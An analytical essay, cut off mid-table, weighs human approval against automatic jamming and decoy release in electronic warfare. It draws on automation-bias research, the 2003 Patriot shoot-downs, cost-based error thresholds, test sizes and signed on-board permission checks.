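time for the person = warning time − classification − display − response start-up

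Approval fits if the remainder covers noticing the prompt, deciding, and pressing a button.

The warning times and machine delays in the table below are invented to show how the subtraction works. Classification and display together take three seconds in every row. The comparison also assumes that a crew needs ten seconds, the longer of two limits that *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave people for identifying an aircraft. The researchers chose that limit rather than deriving it from measured reaction times, and their participants were answering a survey, not flying.

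| Response | Hypothetical warning time | Start-up | Left for the person | Room for a ten-second decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys against a missile already close | 6 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds | No |
| Jamming a radar that has begun to follow the aircraft | 30 seconds | 1 second | 26 seconds | Yes, for two alerts but not for three |
| Turning away from an unknown coastal radar | 5 minutes | 20 seconds | 4 minutes 37 seconds | Yes |
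| Planned jamming at a set time | 1 hour | 1 second | Almost an hour | Yes |

Against the close missile, the crew would have two seconds to approve a response. That may be enough to press a button, but not to look out of the window or check a chart, so approval would be a reflex. The crew would need eight more seconds to decide. A better sensor could provide them by detecting the missile earlier, so removing the crew's consent is not the only remedy. A faster missile would shorten the total time available, and the whole reduction would come out of the crew's time because the machine's delays stay the same.

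In the second row, whether there is time for human approval depends on how many alerts arrive at once. One person handles alerts one after another while the warning times for all of them run simultaneously, so a crew that could comfortably judge one radar may have no time to judge a third.

The crew can use the long wait in the third row for more than the turn. While they watch the unknown radar, they can decide how to respond if the site fires at them, and set the dispenser to release decoys in that event. This is advance authorisation, because nobody would approve the release at the time. But it is far narrower than a mode that someone selected before take-off, since it covers only one emitter, which the people deciding have just been watching. Supporters of approval per effect could accept it without giving up much.

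Advocates of adaptive systems and an article in the trade magazine Intersec (2022) argue that people are too slow. People may be too slow to adjust a signal during a transmission, but in the table, they have 26 seconds for one decision to start jamming and almost an hour for the other.

Replacing the invented numbers would require timing real operators at work. Dyess (1992) did the kind of groundwork this needs in *Operator Task Analysis of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare System*, starting from what the system had to do and then analysing the critical parts of the operator-machine interface. A present-day study would have to time the crew while they were also flying, talking on the radio and handling other alarms, because a busy person will start responding to the prompt later.

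### Following the machine's advice

Even with enough time, human approval is useful only if the person's decision improves on the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice when identifying aircraft. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, and asked them whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

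Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds. In each test round, the participant had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured. In most of these rounds, the participant then saw a recommendation and could change the answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers also randomised whether the recommendation was right.

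Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after seeing a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the rate in the researchers' statistical model was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had got none right.

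Some changes corrected a mistake and others introduced one, so the 23% does not measure automation bias. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that teaching crews about AI might help them use its advice well, but the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who already know about it may differ in other ways.

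Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for military personnel on a task like this, but that is doubtful for trained operators. The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing between two options. People who are that unsure of their own judgement have good reason to take advice but little ability to tell when it is bad.

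Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation. In a cockpit, the display may already identify the signal as probably a missile battery's radar before the crew has formed its own answer, and the crew may then find it harder to disagree. The study did not test the effect of seeing the recommendation first.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied cases from Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. They concluded that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors. They think training, design and organisational processes can reduce this bias.

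### Ignoring alarms and good advice

People can also fail by ignoring a machine that is right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 undergraduates do a demanding hand-eye coordination task while civilian cockpit alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so took an all-or-nothing approach.

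Matching the share of alarms approved to the share that are real works badly when a crew cannot tell which alarms are true. Suppose a crew receives 100 alarms, of which 25 are real, and approves responses to 25 more or less at random. About six of those will be real, so the crew will ignore about 19 real threats. If 75 of the 100 alarms are real and the crew approves responses to 75, it will still ignore about 19 real threats and will also act on about 19 false alarms. In both cases, requiring approval stops many correct responses, and the crew does not identify any errors.

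Real crews would probably do better than this, since they often have other information and, unlike the students in the experiment, risk being shot down. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the experiment, Bliss (1993) found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also modestly affected how often people responded.

The later paper *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that when automation is more reliable than the person, the two together usually do better than the person alone but worse than if the person just followed the automation. When the automation's reliability falls below about 75%, people may keep depending on it even though they would do better to ignore it, a finding the paper attributes partly to the psychologists Wickens and Dixon. False alarms make people less ready to act on a warning, while misses make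 them less willing to assume they are safe when there is no warning.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which people made yes-or-no judgements about a signal, with and without an aid that gave its own judgement and its degree of certainty. The aid's sensitivity was high, equivalent to about 93% correct if signals were present half the time and the aid favoured neither answer. People using it still performed poorly. Their results were close to those predicted by the least efficient of several models of how a person might combine two sources of information. Pairs of people working together made much better use of each other's judgement.

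These results don't contradict the evidence of automation bias, because the same person can accept bad advice at one time and reject good advice at another. To catch errors, an approver has to disagree with the machine more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A crew that rejects one prompt in ten at random blocks a tenth of the correct responses and lets through nine-tenths of the mistakes. To do better, the crew needs evidence the machine didn't have, or a reason to doubt the machine's evidence. The effect on the overall error rate depends on how often the person and the machine make the same mistakes.

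### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In the two friendly-fire shoot-downs by Patriot batteries in Iraq, trained crews made wartime decisions with the system's label for the target in front of them. Both were missile engagements, so they apply to electronic warfare only by analogy. One difference is that a crew can switch off a jammer but cannot reverse a missile strike.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry in enough detail to distinguish the aircraft's classification from the decision to fire.

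Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on radars, for several reasons. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft also failed to answer the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft, most probably because its equipment had lost power, a fault the cockpit might not have displayed. A second, unencrypted set of identification codes might have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

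In the summary, operating "autonomously" means that the battery's crew were largely cut off from their headquarters, not that the launcher fired by itself. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and did not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The decision to launch was the crew's, and they had about a minute to make it. They saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, challenged it, got no reply and fired in self-defence. US Central Command's investigators found that they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

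The crew had a minute, six times the allowance in the time budget above, and still approved the mistake. Time pressure may have contributed, but the inquiry's findings point more to what the crew knew and how the Army had trained them. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. The board thought that a better view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed.

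The training problem extended beyond this crew. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. An approver whose skills have weakened in this way can add little to the software's assessment.

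Less public information is available about the second shoot-down, of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died. The AI Incident Database, which hosts a copy of The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), describes the pilot in its title for the case as killed "upon approval to fire". The title is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, people approved both fatal launches.

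The batteries' degree of automation is harder to establish. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked with Patriot from the late 1970s, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that the system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic". In the British summary, however, the crew made the decision and launched the missile. These accounts are consistent if most steps before the launch were automated and the last was left to people, but neither official summary specifies which mode the battery was in.

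The Patriot crew decided to fire at the Tornado, so a rule requiring human approval would not by itself have changed the outcome. Such a rule might have saved the aircraft if Patriot had fired without a human decision. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, and added that this would require new software, displays and training.

The batteries' error rate also depends on whether one counts engagements or observations of friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft among eleven targets, the other nine being Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the 60 deployed batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shoot-down. An operator might therefore never have seen the system make a mistake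 before the night of a shoot-down.

The third incident, in which an American fighter destroyed a Patriot radar, is the closest to the transport aircraft's situation because the mistake concerned a radar on the ground and a pilot made the decision. The Defense Science Board says the Patriot was believed to be an enemy missile system. The incident shows that a person can badly misjudge whether a radar is hostile, but not whether software would have done better, because the board's summary does not describe the pilot's display or the time available.

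### How the evidence bears on the three views

Supporters of requiring human approval for each effect can argue that there is enough time for it in most cases. Planned jamming and a turn away from a coastal radar leave ample time, and self-protection jamming may too if the crew has only one or two alerts to handle. Supporters can also read the Tornado inquiry as a case for giving the approver better information, since the Army could have supplied the missing communications and codes. But they cannot treat human approval as a sufficient safeguard, because the Patriot crew had authority, training and about a minute to decide, and still shot down the Tornado.

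The case for advance authorisation is strongest when the missile is already close, because approval takes time and the crew can check almost nothing. Another reason, from the experiments, is that a person who overrules a reliable machine can make the result worse, but this applies only if the machine is reliable where the commander will use it. Patriot performed well against Iraq's ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board, but its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that an advance authorisation to fire at them would also have covered the Tornado.

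Advocates of adaptive responses can argue that people are too slow to approve every change within a transmission. The studies of trust give their case less support, because they did not test a system that learns during use. If crews learn from experience when to doubt a jammer, an update in flight could make that experience out of date, and crews might keep trusting the jammer in situations where it used to be right. This is an inference that a trial could check.

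None of the studies above measured how many of a current AI system's errors an electronic-warfare operator caught, and results from other software may not carry over. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another, and that people should specify the system they mean. They list automation bias among the common objections to decision-support software, along with action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing. A prompt that offers a crew the chance to jam might encourage both.

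A pilot study with the Brazilian Air Force is closer in subject, although it concerns much slower work. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four image analysts a ten-question test based on the manual they use to identify radars and other electronic equipment in photographs. The analysts, who could consult only the manual, averaged 8 out of 10 and took 26.5 minutes. A language model that ran offline and retrieved passages from the manual also scored 8 and took 7.1 minutes. At about 43 seconds a question, the model would be fast enough to help plan the next day's jamming but too slow to help respond to a missile.

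The analysts and the model worked separately, so the result does not show whether an analyst would have noticed the model's two wrong answers. Dantas and colleagues plan to compare analysts working with and without the system. An equivalent trial for electronic warfare would run the same simulated flights with the software alone, the operators alone and the two together. The researchers would have to plant wrong labels rarely enough for the operators to come to trust the software first, and count both the mistakes the operators caught and the correct responses they blocked. They should also vary the warning time to find out how many seconds an operator needs for the checking to help.

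## Why tolerable error rates differ between labels and automatic effects

Such a trial could measure how often the software is wrong and how often the crew notice. A commander would still have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, which depends on how rare real threats are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The numbers below are hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

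### Ten thousand signals

Over several flights along the coast, the transport aircraft's receiver picks up 10,000 signals, of which 10 come from real threats. The base rate, or the share of signals that come from real threats, is therefore 0.1%. The classifier detects 99% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other signals.

On average, the 10 threats set off 9.9 alarms and the 9,990 harmless signals set off 99.9. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

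9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

The classifier gets 99% of all signals right, but about ten in eleven of its threat labels are wrong because harmless signals outnumber threats by 999 to 1. The roughly 1% of harmless signals it mislabels as threats is about ten times the number of threats.

The problem is familiar wherever machines look for rare dangers. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, noted that often only a small proportion of warnings are true, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Axelsson (1999) studied software that detects break-ins to computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance. For a substantial share of the alarms to be real, that rate might have to be about 1 in 100,000, which Axelsson thought might be unattainable.

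If the classifier only labels signals on a display, its false alarms interrupt the transport aircraft's crew unnecessarily about 100 times, but if its output triggers a jammer automatically, the same errors set off the jammer about 100 times. A reviewer who wrongly approves 5% of the false alarms would reduce that to about five. To match that without a reviewer, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of 5 in 9,990, or about 0.05%, one-twentieth of the original rate.

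Engineers could try to reach 0.05% by making the existing classifier stricter. A classifier typically scores each signal and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold, so a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. If the scores of threats and non-threats follow two bell curves of equal width, a common textbook assumption, cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.05% would lower detection from 99% to about 91%. Avoiding this loss would take a better classifier or better sensors.

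### When the reviewer and the classifier make the same mistakes

The estimate of five false effects assumes that every false alarm is equally easy to reject. But some will come from a fishing boat the crew can see from the window, and others from a ferry in fog whose radar closely resembles the missile battery's. With the ferry, the crew may have no better evidence than the software had.

If 80 of the 100 false alarms are easy and the reviewer approves 5% of those, four false effects follow. If the reviewer approves 90% of the 20 hard ones, another 18 follow, for a total of 22, more than four times the original estimate. A commander who relied on an exercise that used only easy false alarms would have an accurate 5% approval rate for those alarms but would underestimate the total number of false effects.

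A better classifier might not help much either. If engineers eliminated all 80 easy false alarms, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.2%, but false effects would fall only from 22 to 18. The reviewer would then be approving nine out of ten of the remaining false alarms. Someone reading the log might blame automation bias, although the reviewer's judgement had not changed.

Elvers and Elrif (1997) found this kind of loss in an experiment reported in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. A person and an automatic alarm watched a system for abnormal states, using information that was independent, partly shared or fully shared. The more information the two shared, the worse they were together at telling normal states from abnormal ones. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, particularly when the two shared much of their information,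 which Elvers and Elrif considered probably closer to real life.

Repeating the observation has the same weakness. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when real intruders are rare, while ignoring the alarms makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. On the aircraft, the crew could wait for a second alarm from the same emitter. If the classifier's errors were independent, a second alarm would raise the chance of a real threat from 9% to about 91%. But the ferry's radar will probably look like the battery's the second time too, so the crew would use up some of their warning time and learn little. Checking a different sensor or calling the harbour would be more useful.

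### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Counting false effects treats a wasted flare and a blinded harbour as equal. Decision theory handles the difference by giving each mistake a cost. Let C_F be the cost of acting on a non-threat, C_M the cost of failing to act on a real threat, and p the probability that the signal is a threat. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_M. The two are equal when p reaches the action threshold:

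p* = C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Above p*, acting leads to a smaller loss on average than not acting. This is a simple case of the rule for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

If failing to answer a real threat causes a loss of 1,000 units and wasting a decoy causes a loss of 1, then p*, the lowest probability of a real threat that justifies the response, is 1/1,001 for the decoy, or about 0.1%. If jamming the wrong radar causes a loss of 200 because of its side effects, p* for jamming is 200/1,200, or about 17%. The same label for the same signal, if it is right 9% of the time, therefore justifies releasing the decoy but not jamming. At 9%, the expected loss is about 0.9 for releasing the decoy, 182 for jamming and 90 for doing nothing.

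The table below gives totals for all 10,000 signals to show how much a reviewer helps. It uses the earlier example of a reviewer who approves 5% of false alarms, with the added assumption that this reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of the correct ones.

| Arrangement | False effects | Threats unanswered | Total cost with decoys | Total cost with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
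| Respond automatically | 100 | 0.1 | 200 | 20,080 |
| Respond if the reviewer approves | 5 | 1.1 | 1,095 | 2,090 |

The automatic jammer leads to twice the loss of having no jammer, and adding the reviewer cuts that loss by about nine-tenths. With decoys, the same reviewer makes the loss more than five times greater, because stopping 95 wasted flares prevents only 95 units of loss, while each refusal to release flares against a real threat adds 1,000. A reviewer would reduce the loss from decoys only by refusing flares for fewer than one real threat in a hundred.

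The acceptable error rate for a classifier therefore depends on the effect it triggers, so the same classifier can have different acceptable rates. The rate for the jammer also depends on what the commander compares it with. An automatic jammer that still detects 99% of threats is better than no jammer once its false-alarm rate falls below about 0.5%. To cause as few false effects as the reviewed jammer, it needs a rate of 0.05%. Supporters of automatic responses may be comparing it with no jammer, while supporters of human approval may be comparing it with the reviewed one.

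The jamming result depends heavily on how common real threats are, which nobody is likely to know precisely. With 20 real threats among the 10,000 signals instead of 10, the label would be right about 17% of the time, almost exactly at the threshold for jamming. With 1,000, as might happen in open war, it would be right about 92% of the time. Automatic jamming might therefore be justified off a hostile coast but not off a quiet one, even with the same software and the same harm from each kind of error. This is a further reason to limit an advance authorisation by place and duration, and to have intelligence staff estimate how common threats are there.

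### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that a correct action does no harm and always works. But if the jamming blinds the harbour, it does so whether or not the radar belongs to a missile battery. Counting the 200 units in both cases raises the threshold from 17% to 20%. If the jamming also works only half the time, the threshold rises to 40%. The same two corrections raise the threshold for a decoy to only 0.2%, still far below 9%.

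The threshold for decoys also depends on how many are left. At 0.1%, it is about the same as the base rate, so by the formula, releasing a decoy at every one of the 10,000 signals would roughly break even, but no aircraft carries that many. Wasting a flare does little harm while the dispenser is full, but the last one may be the only protection left. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the crew will need it later in the flight, wasting it means an expected loss of about 100 units, and the threshold rises to about 9%, roughly the label's own reliability. An automatic mode that makes sense at the start of a flight may therefore stop making sense near the end, so a good authorisation would reserve some decoys for release by hand.

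Perello Nieto's University of Bristol slides, *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, note that optimal decisions require the true probability of each outcome, but in practice people use estimates. The framework also assumes that the harm from a decision depends only on the true class and the predicted one, so it cannot by itself distinguish between jamming in an empty sea and jamming beside a busy port. People also disagree about how much harm mistaken jamming does. Writing down the estimates of harm is still useful, because a commander who jams on a threat label with a 9% chance of being right has accepted, knowingly or not, that missing a threat is at least ten times as bad as jamming by mistake.

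### Setting the alarm for the crew as well as the machine

A wrong label on a display still takes up the crew's attention. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems in which a machine raises an alarm and a person then checks the data and decides. They modelled the machine and the person as two observers of noisy information whose errors partly overlap. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the machine and person together, because it also affects how the person monitors. They found that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could improve performance substantially.

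The coastal example shows how a less sensitive alarm can lead to more correct responses. Suppose the crew have time to check 20 alarms properly over the series of flights and ignore the rest. At the original setting, the classifier raises about 110 alarms, of which 9.9 are real. If the crew choose 20 at random, they will find about two real threats. At the stricter setting, with 91% detection and 0.05% false alarms, the classifier raises about 14 alarms, of which nine are real, and the crew can check them all. They respond to more than four times as many real threats, even though the classifier misses more.

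An automatic dispenser is not limited by the crew's attention. With the same bell curves and costs, and enough decoys on board, the original 1% setting is about the best one for automatic decoys. Moving to the stricter setting would save 95 flares but leave nearly one more threat unanswered. A cheap automatic effect can therefore tolerate more false alarms than a display that takes up a busy crew's attention, although people usually expect automation to need the lower error rate.

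Displays need not always be strict. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while watching for aircraft on a collision course. An automatic alert made 20 errors among 80 aircraft in each experiment, with 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. The setting with more false alarms made the pilots less ready to comply with an alert but improved their accuracy and tracking.

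In that experiment, however, more than half of the 80 aircraft were on a collision course, so the alert was right 72% of the time even with 16 false alarms. Pilots have good reason to check such an alert, but they might treat one that is right 9% of the time very differently.

The best threshold also varies between people. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, asked 47 people to correct text with a simulated spell-checker that sometimes missed mistakes or marked correct words as wrong. Among the more able participants, a more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30% on the easier passages, but the better setting depended on both ability and difficulty. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting that helped them more. A spell-checker is very different from a radar warning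 receiver, and Gadala and colleagues expect the right adjustments to differ between applications, but the result is still a reason to test crews when choosing the display's threshold, as well as asking which setting they prefer.

False alarms can also distract people from dangers the machine has missed. Gadala and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which more false prompts led readers to overlook more signs of possible cancer in the areas without prompts. The equivalent in a cockpit would be a crew watching the display and missing a missile visible from the window.

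### How many trials a low error rate needs

A commander who accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.05% still needs evidence that the classifier achieves it. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than r, testers need enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%. For small rates, the answer is approximately:

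n ≈ 3 / r

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 harmless signals with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000. One false alarm during the test raises the second number to about 9,500. Testers must also measure the detection rate on separate trials with real or simulated threats, and about 300 such trials without a miss would support a claim of 99% detection.

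A classifier whose true false-alarm rate was exactly at the 0.05% limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires getting through 6,000 signals without a false alarm. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 57,000. A manufacturer that wants to be reasonably sure of passing therefore has to build something far better than the commander asked for, or pay for a longer test that allows some failures.

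Adding a reviewer only partly avoids the problem. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate and a reviewer who approves 5% of those false alarms also give a combined rate of 0.05%. Testers could confirm the reviewer's 5% with about 60 false alarms if the reviewer approved none of them, but the classifier would have to process about 6,000 harmless signals to produce that many. This still saves the reviewer a great deal of time, because software can work through recordings overnight. Testers might save more time by inventing the 60 false alarms, but these could be easier to reject than the ones the classifier produces.

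Counting related trials as independent does the most to make a test look larger than it is. Six thousand pulses from one fishing boat's radar are closer to one trial than to 6,000, because the classifier will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. A convincing test needs many different emitters, in different places and weather.

Official testing of electronic-warfare equipment can fall short of these demands. The Pentagon's operational test office assessed EPAWSS, the F-15 fighter's electronic-warfare suite, in live flights against various US aircraft standing in for enemy ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat Less Clear*, the office lacked adequate data to assess how well the suite's electronic attack works. The open-air ranges did not represent the threats well enough, and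 testers had not collected comparison data from flights without the suite.

The same assessment recorded a significant number of "built-in test false alarms", which had become less of a problem since the end of developmental testing. These were false reports of faults in the suite's own equipment, so they do not measure how often it would mistake a harmless signal for an attack. A commander who wanted to release decoys automatically on a missile warning would need the missile detector's false-alarm rate, measured in surroundings like those on the planned route, because that rate determines how many decoys are wasted.

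### Noise, unfamiliar signals and misplaced confidence

The example gives the classifier one false-alarm rate for all conditions, but recent experiments suggest that real rates vary a good deal with the signal. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could tell 12 radio transmitters apart by small differences in their hardware. The transmitters were the same model and came from a single batch, so this was harder than telling one type of radar from another. The team recorded each one sending radar-like pulses in a chamber that suppresses echoes, then added noise to the recordings.

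White and colleagues' best neural network scored above 0.98 out of 1 when the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise. When the signal was 10 times as strong, the score fell to 0.71 for one kind of pulse and 0.57 for the other. When signal and noise were equally strong, the network did little better than guessing. An error rate measured on strong, clean signals may therefore be far too optimistic for a distant radar that the aircraft's receiver can barely detect. White and colleagues trained and tested the network on one receiver channel and one recording session. They also recorded the transmitters through other channels, on a second day and after heating them, but left testing the network on those recordings to later work.

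An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the classes it knows, so it may confidently mislabel fishing radars that were absent from its training data. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026) tested add-on software that flags unfamiliar transmitters in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*. They used recordings of four mobile-phone base stations in Salt Lake City, training the classifier on three and holding back the fourth as the unknown.

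They reported how often the add-on misjudged one group of signals, familiar or unfamiliar, when it was set to judge 95% of the other group correctly. The best method that had no sample of the unknown transmitter to learn from misjudged 33%. Error rates varied considerably with the day of the recording. One method got only 13% wrong on the easier day, while every method got between 54% and 69% wrong on the harder day. The tests used only four unknown transmitters, one at a time, so these rates are a poor guide to how the software would perform along a coastline. But they suggest that a commander cannot yet assume the software will detect when a signal comes from an unfamiliar transmitter.

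In related work, Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026) combine two such detectors with a radio-signal classifier in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*. A flag of this kind could let a system degrade gracefully when it receives unfamiliar signals, as well as when its equipment is faulty. The system would only label those signals for the crew, who would need time to look at them.

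The cost formula requires a probability, and a classifier's reported confidence may be the wrong one to use. A well-calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, describe neural networks that identify how a radio signal carries its information as "frequently overconfident", and say this is particularly harmful in noisy and unfamiliar conditions. They train several networks from different random starting points and average their outputs, so that disagreement between the networks shows up as uncertainty. They report that this captured uncertainty better than earlier methods, including on weak signals and signals they had deliberately distorted.

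*MUSE* (2026) describes a model for sensing with radio waves, which is a different task from identifying emitters. The model was overconfident on all four datasets used to assess its calibration. Its developers reduced the calibration error by 45% to 70% by rescaling the model's scores with a single number for each dataset, chosen using held-back examples. They also had the model give a short list of possible answers where necessary. The lists averaged 1.24 entries and contained the correct answer 89% of the time, close to the target of 90%. A crew might find a list such as "missile battery or fishing boat" more useful than one label with a percentage.

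Rescaling corrects the confidence only for conditions like those in the held-back examples. Developers often give a classifier a much higher proportion of threats than it will meet in service, so that it has enough to learn from. If half of the test signals are threats, a classifier with 99% detection and 1% false alarms is right in 99% of its alarms, and a display showing "99%" is perfectly calibrated for that test. Off the coast, where one signal in a thousand is a threat, only 9% of its alarms are right. A jammer that compared the displayed 99% with its 17% threshold would transmit, although the expected harm from transmitting is twice that from holding back. Engineers can correct the figure for the local base rate, but someone has to estimate that rate before the flight and revise it as the situation changes.

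### False alarms that an opponent provokes

This arithmetic is based on a steady rate of accidental false alarms, but an opponent can change the rate by choosing which signals the aircraft receives. If the missile battery's crew found one harmless signal that the classifier mistook for a threat nine times out of ten, they could send it repeatedly. A hundred repetitions would add 90 false alarms to the 100 the aircraft already had, and the label's reliability would fall from 9% to 5%. The false-alarm rate on ordinary signals would still be 1%, so even a flawless test of that rate would not have predicted the drop.

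A classifier's error rate depends on the mixture of signals it receives. Testers who calculate that 6,000 trials are enough assume that the signals in service will resemble those in the test, which is reasonable for fishing boats but not for an adversary looking for signals that the classifier gets wrong. White and colleagues note that a single software-defined transmitter could imitate several radars operating at once. They also suggest that small hardware differences may be hard to copy, so recognising individual transmitters could help expose an imitation, although in their own results this recognition quickly becomes less reliable as noise increases.

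The opponent's gain from provoking a false alarm depends on what the alarm starts. Provoked labels waste the crew's attention and lead them to ignore the display. Provoked decoy releases empty the dispenser before the real missile arrives, so they do more harm than accidental ones. Provoked jamming may be worse, because the aircraft itself then harms the harbour, and the opponent can watch how the aircraft responds. Human approval gives some protection that the 5% figure does not reflect, since a person may find it odd that the same threat has appeared 30 times without firing, but a flood of alarms could overwhelm the person too.

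Requiring evidence from a second kind of sensor makes provocation harder, because the opponent has to deceive both. The staff can also limit the number of automatic effects, whatever the classifier reports. If the dispenser may release 10 decoys automatically before a person has to renew the permission, an opponent can waste at most 10. The opponent can also try to use up the allowance just before attacking, so the staff have to leave enough decoys for the crew to release by hand. Unlike a tested error rate, a count limit caps the loss even if the opponent has found a signal that fools the classifier every time.

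## Whether permissions can be enforced on the platform when the link is lost

A cap of ten automatic decoy releases protects the transport aircraft only if something on board counts the releases and blocks the eleventh. Something must also enforce the other limits in a commander's permission, such as place and time. A crew could do some of this, but an uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board. Suppose a drone with decoys and a jammer flies ahead of the transport aircraft along the same coast, while the drone's commander is ashore.

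The commander could keep the check at headquarters and have the drone request permission before each effect. The link would then have to work during a fight, when it is most likely to fail. The enemy may jam it. Friendly forces may jam it by accident, since jamming aimed at an enemy radio can cover frequencies the link uses, and the drone's own jammer can drown out its receiver. In *Testing of Policy-Based Dynamic Spectrum Access Radios*, a test plan written largely by US Army and Navy engineers, Boksiner, Chang and colleagues (2010) call "intentional and unintentional jamming" a major concern. Hills and distance can also break the link.

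If permissions are checked only at headquarters and the link fails, the drone must either stop all its effects or carry on without limits. A local permission check runs on the drone and blocks any effect outside the permissions stored there, so the drone can keep operating within the limits the commander set before the link failed.

### From a proposal to an answer

The commander's staff load a permission into the drone before take-off or send it over the link. The permission has an expiry time and a digital signature, which is a code the issuer computes from the permission's contents with a secret key. The drone can use the signature to confirm who issued the permission and that nobody has altered it since, without contacting headquarters.

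During the flight, the drone's AI classifies a coastal radar as belonging to a missile battery and proposes to jam it. The proposal goes to the check, a separate and much simpler piece of software. The check first confirms that the permission has a valid signature and has not expired. It then compares the proposal with the permission item by item, as in this invented case.

| Item | Proposal | Permission | Result |
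|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Jamming | Decoys or jamming | Within the limit |
| Frequency band | Bands A and B | Band A | Too wide |
| Place | Northern bay | Northern bay | Within the limit |
| Time | 11:50 to 12:05 | Until 12:00 | Too long |
| Threat class | Missile battery's radar | Missile battery's radar | Within the limit, if the label is right |

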